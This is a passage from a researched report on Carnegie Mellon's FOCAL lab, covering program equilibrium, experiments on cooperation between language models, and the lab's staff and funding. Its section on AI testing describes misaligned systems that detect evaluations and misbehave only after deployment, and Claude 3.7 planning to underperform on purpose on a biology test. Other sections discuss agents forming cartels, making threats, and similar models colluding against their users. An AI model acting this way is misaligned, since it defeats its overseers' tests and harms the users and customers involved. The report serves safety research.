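Many owners will prefer to keep their programs secret. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of trading firms, which hide their programs because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. He expects owners to be open when they want to cooperate and need others to believe them, as with the charitable funds. He also sees governments as a partial human precedent, since they have constitutions and announce rules such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. In his 2023 talk, Conitzer called the basic idea "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

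Some evidence suggests that language models could use openness if they had it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

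They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Some copies had instructions to deceive when it helped them, and these wrote programs with feints to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types spread, purely self-interested programs took over in a game about collecting coins, while in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on the record of past play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency. Their strategies were also Python programs, which are far easier to read than the neural networks that run most AI agents.

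Copying is a safer assumption, since many people already use the same model. But a copy cooperates with another copy only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that the philosophy of decision theory offers little guidance on building a learning system that reasons this way.

### Do language models behave like the players in the theory?

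A theorem about equilibrium concerns players who respond perfectly to each other. Researchers from FOCAL and the University of Toronto tested how far such results carry over to language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of arrangement that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened.
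- Under reputation, players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone has seen. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
- A contract sets payments between players that depend on what they do.

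The contract is the most powerful of these. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both sign a contract requiring anyone who defects to pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

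The researchers used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common good or benefit from the others' contributions without contributing. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds. The models wrote and voted on proposals for mediators and contracts. The researchers ran each combination of game, arrangement and players three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

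They put the results on a scale where 0 is what the models would earn if all defected and 1 is what they would earn if all cooperated. They also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
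| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without help, the newer models nearly always defected, including in the traveler's dilemma, so the agenda's pessimism about such games was justified for these models. The instruction to maximise points must account for some of the defection. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated, doing so about half the time in three of the four games.

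The theory was less useful for predicting which remedy would work. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of arrangement can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, yet contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain and the fuller reputation system only 23%. The gap between repetition and mediators is less certain, because their margins of error overlap. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Shortening the expected length of play made reputation work better, although it should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. These results are consistent with the theorem, because universal defection is also an equilibrium under every arrangement.

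The last column is more encouraging for the theorists, because the models that did best also played more as the theory predicts. But in that simulation the weaker models only became rarer, and no model learned anything.

Mediators and contracts also require a third party that all the players trust or a way to enforce payments, which FOCAL's researchers try to do without in much of their theory. Repetition needs neither, so its rise to 0.99 is the most striking result in the table. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test agents that read each other's code, leaving that to future work.

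### Threats and cartels

The abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund the lab, acknowledges that an agent that understands others well can deceive and manipulate them, and that one that can commit to a fair agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat. Dafoe and colleagues add that a group may use its skill at cooperating to exclude everyone else.

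Oesterheld described to Filan an example of this problem from program equilibrium, in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. The first player enforces this with a program that always defects unless the other accepts the terms. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player accepts because refusing would bring only 1. The transparency that lets two programs share the gains equally can therefore also let one demand most of them.

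Collusion is a more immediate worry, since companies already use software to set prices. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, Oesterheld's program can sustain a cartel, and the customers who pay those prices aren't players in the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that people often want AI systems to compete. Some safety proposals even depend on competition, such as having two systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. Conitzer and Oesterheld reply that the same theory can help people prevent cooperation by showing when it is likely to arise. This is a fair answer for regulators if they can act on the results as quickly as the companies can.

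The Cooperative AI Foundation responds by funding "differential progress", meaning research that does more to advance abilities that raise welfare in many settings than abilities that are just as useful for deception or coercion. This rule is sensible, but program equilibrium fits it badly because the same technique can produce fair or extortionate bargains. The lab's work on safe Pareto improvements fits it better because no player can end up worse off than before. However, two companies could use a safe Pareto improvement to avoid a price war, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

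## How the lab has grown since 2022

As far as public records show, FOCAL has stayed small and grown slowly. In November 2023, almost two years after the lab's initial funding began, Carnegie Mellon University (2023) advertised a postdoctoral position in the new lab Conitzer was setting up. The ideal candidate would know game theory, multi-agent systems and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief), though the university did not require all three. FOCAL's home page still described it as a new lab when it offered a course in spring 2025.

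### The people

Caspar Oesterheld was the lab's assistant director while still a doctoral student, according to a Future of Life Institute profile that places him in its "class of 2023". Before joining Conitzer in 2018, he worked for two years as a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity that works on the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring, according to CLR's *Team*. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* reports that he has since finished his doctorate and moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but gives no dates.

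Emery Cooper also came to the lab by way of CLR, after a summer fellowship there in 2020, and was later the first author of the 2024 paper on simulation-based program equilibria. Vojtěch Kovařík was the first author of the lab's 2023 paper on simulating other players. By August 2025 he listed the Czech Technical University in Prague as his affiliation. The dates when Cooper and Kovařík were with the lab do not seem to be public.

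Two doctoral students, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, have written much of the lab's recent work. Tewolde studied mathematics in Darmstadt and London and worked on machine learning for renewable energy before he came to Carnegie Mellon. On his website, written in his second year, he names Conitzer as his adviser and FOCAL as his lab. Berker was publishing with Conitzer by 2024 and lists FOCAL as an affiliation on a paper from August 2026.

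CLR also has ties to the lab's main funder. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded CLR in 2013, later co-founded the organisation that gave FOCAL $3 million, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Jesse Clifton, the Macroscopic grantmaker who sits on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, is also a CLR trustee. Some of the lab's early researchers therefore came from the same circle as its main funder. Ideas have also passed between CLR and the lab. CLR now has its own research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the subject of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper.

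### Which papers belong to the lab

Not all of Conitzer's papers are FOCAL's. His page on ML Anthology (*Conitzer, Vincent*), an index of papers from the main AI conferences, lists 22 from 2023 to 2026. Sixteen of them have Oesterheld, Cooper, Kovařík, Tewolde or Berker as a co-author.

This is a crude test. It correctly excludes a 2026 paper on modelling human decisions, which Conitzer wrote with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others as part of a collaboration on moral AI that began long before the lab. But it includes a 2026 paper by Berker, Conitzer and two others on how to choose among rules for combining rankings, which is closer to Conitzer's doctoral work on voting than to cooperation between machines. Tuomas Sandholm, his former adviser, co-wrote six of the 22 papers, mostly on the theory and computation of equilibria. Papers like these are hard to classify as either the lab's work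 or part of Conitzer's other research.

### Paying to look inside the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* is clearly the lab's work. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer presented it in 2023 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. The paper is about games in which one player can run another's program to find out what that player will do.

In the trust game from the 2023 agenda, a gift of $10 becomes $30 in the recipient's hands, but a giver facing a selfish recipient gives nothing. This changes if the giver can pay $1 for a simulation that shows whether the recipient's program will send back $15 or keep everything, even when the program chooses at random. The giver then hands over the $10 only if the program will send back the $15.

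If the recipient returns money with probability q, a giver who trusts without checking gains 5q − 10(1 − q) = 15q − 10 on average. A giver who pays for a simulation gains 5q − 1. The recipient can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the giver would then stop checking and the recipient could keep the $30 undetected. The giver's two average gains are equal when q is 0.9. If the giver also checks half the time, the recipient earns $15 on average from either choice, and neither side can do better by changing. The giver then makes $3.50 on average and the recipient $15, whereas without simulation both would have made nothing.

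The recipient is more honest when simulation is cheaper. When simulation costs ten cents, the recipient returns money 99% of the time. Above about $3.33, simulation costs more than it is worth, and the giver keeps the $10. Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee a good result, because there is still an equilibrium in which the giver never gives and the recipient would always keep the money.

### Agents that forget, and tests they might recognise

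Tewolde's theoretical work is mainly about players with imperfect recall, who may not remember what they have done or even whether they have faced the same decision before. Imperfect recall is ordinary for software, because a developer can restart a program, wipe its memory, or run many copies that share no information. Economists have mostly treated such players as a curiosity.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and, if it behaves well, deploys a second copy. A good test looks just like real use, so the second copy can't tell that a test has already taken place. The system is then in the same position as a player that has forgotten its first move.

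Suppose the system is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers don't want, and gets a payoff of 1 if it misbehaves after deployment and 0 otherwise. If it can recognise the test, it behaves during the test, misbehaves afterwards and gets 1. If it can't, it has to misbehave with the same probability, d, on both occasions. It succeeds only if it behaves the first time and misbehaves the second, which has probability (1 − d)d. Its best choice is d = 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 1/4.

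With more occasions and more kinds of decision, the expected payoff becomes a longer polynomial in many variables, and maximising such polynomials is intractable in general. Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Paul Goldberg studied this problem for single players in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), and a larger group extended the work to several players the next year. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2025), Berker, Tewolde and three colleagues studied how much a player gains from remembering. In the testing example, the system's expected payoff is four times as high if it can recognise the test, which the evaluator aims to prevent.

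The testing paper argues that tests will stop being informative about advanced systems unless designers account for systems that understand their situation and reason about it, and that game theory can help designers do this. To support the first claim, Kovařík and colleagues collect cases in which tests misled people even though no system was trying to deceive them. In one, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rewarding it when human judges approved, and the hand learned to appear to grasp the object instead. In a more recent case, the language model Claude 3.7 reasoned that high marks in a biology test would prevent its release and planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that the test was probably about its honesty and answered correctly.

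For the second claim, they imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. The company starts by assuming a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code at random 1% of the time. If the assistant passes every test, the chance that it is misaligned falls below one in 20,000. But this figure depends entirely on the assumption of randomness, because a misaligned assistant that could recognise the tests would pass them all and the company would learn nothing from the results.

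The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is less secure, because it is obvious without game theory that a deceptive system will behave well while it is being tested. A formal model is useful when a company can use it to decide how many tests to run or how realistic to make them, and that requires estimates of the system's goals and knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues present their own models as basic illustrations.

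### Whose preferences should a model learn?

Conitzer, Tewolde and ten others, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, presented the 2024 paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* at the machine learning conference ICML. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and people disagree. They argue that developers should handle this disagreement using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways of combining preferences.

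Averaging isn't a neutral solution. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so a developer who trains a model to follow a single ranking overrules at least one of them, perhaps without noticing.

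This paper continues work on the 2019 agenda's question of how a system should act for many people at once. It has less to do with cooperation between AI systems. It has twelve authors from many institutions, so it is at most partly FOCAL's work. As a position paper, it argues for a method but doesn't test one.

### Models that are told they are alike

In 2026 the lab's researchers turned to experiments with language models. In April, Tewolde and colleagues published their comparison of contracts, mediators and other remedies. In August, Tewolde, Berker and Conitzer joined two outside researchers to study an idea from the Duke years, that similar agents have a reason to cooperate because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Oesterheld, Conitzer and others had shown in 2023 how programs might use a trustworthy measure of how much they differ from each other, but had not said where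 such a measure would come from.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Without a similarity score, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

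The paper offers a simple theory of the majority's behaviour. Each player assumes that if it changes its choice, the other will make the same change with probability b. For example, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both are cooperating, a player that switches to defection expects 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b is more than one half. If both are defecting, a player that switches to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than 1 when b is more than one half. Above that value, mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium in which both players do the same thing. When b is 0, the theory gives the ordinary equilibrium of game theory.

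Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would reject the assumption and defect whatever the score. They offer their theory mainly as a description of what models do. That makes it relevant to a gap in the 2023 agenda, where Conitzer and Oesterheld had found little guidance on how to build a learning system that treats its own choice as evidence about a copy's. Several commercial models already appear to reason that way. Their written reasoning appealed mostly to self-interest and hardly ever to the common good.

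When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, however, only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, identified it as meaningless, and even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. So some models may be responding more to the word "similar" than to evidence about the other player.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores from the models' answers to four sets of questions. In one version they used a fixed formula, usually the share of answers on which two models agreed. In the other, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the score. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated:

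| Questions used for the score | Score from a formula | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last row, the models answered the exam so differently that the formula led them to defect almost always. When they judged their similarity themselves, they found each other much more alike and cooperated more than half the time. This raised their payoffs here, but a model that judges every player to be like itself is easy to exploit, and a dishonest player could make up a high similarity score. Kundu and colleagues raise that danger, along with the possibility that similar agents will collude against their users.

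Conitzer also co-authored *The Memory Curse* (2026), which describes how language models cooperate less when they have a longer memory of past play. It is unclear whether this is a FOCAL paper, but it is consistent with a puzzling result from the lab. Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation worked better when models could see fewer past rounds, although in theory more information should make it easier to reward cooperators.

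### Teaching and outreach

In spring 2025 FOCAL offered a course at Carnegie Mellon called Foundations of Cooperative AI, which it describes as somewhat broader than the lab's own research. The lab's home page directs visitors to recorded talks that introduce its work. Conitzer gave a talk in December 2023.

There is little evidence for the rest of the lab's outreach. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its list of grants that FOCAL contributes workshops, online seminar series and visitor programmes, but it names no event, date or visitor. The best-documented public event connected with Conitzer in these years was a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, in which 117 teams submitted AI agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Conitzer co-wrote the paper about it with many others, but the contest was not run by the lab, and the foundation had paid for it through a separate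 grant of $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Money, size and leadership in late 2026

The founding gifts have run out or will soon, since even the larger one was due to end by the start of 2027.

The clearest evidence of the lab's current funding is an acknowledgment in the August 2026 paper by Kundu and colleagues. In it, Tewolde, Berker and Conitzer thank the lab's founding donors, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, as well as a charitable fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the dangers of AI. Tewolde and Berker also had doctoral fellowships in cooperative AI. The acknowledgment gives no amounts or dates, so it may refer to new grants or to what was left of the old ones. The foundation's public list doesn't resolve this because it was last updated in December 2024. No public record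 seems to show the lab's current budget.

Conitzer still directs FOCAL, according to his Carnegie Mellon profile. The profile also lists a post at Oxford, but that has ended, and the Institute for Ethics in AI now lists him among its former staff, with the dates 2020 to 2025. There appears to have been no announcement of a new assistant director after Oesterheld, and no published headcount. The August paper names three people at the lab, Conitzer and his two doctoral students, but there may be others who had no part in that study.
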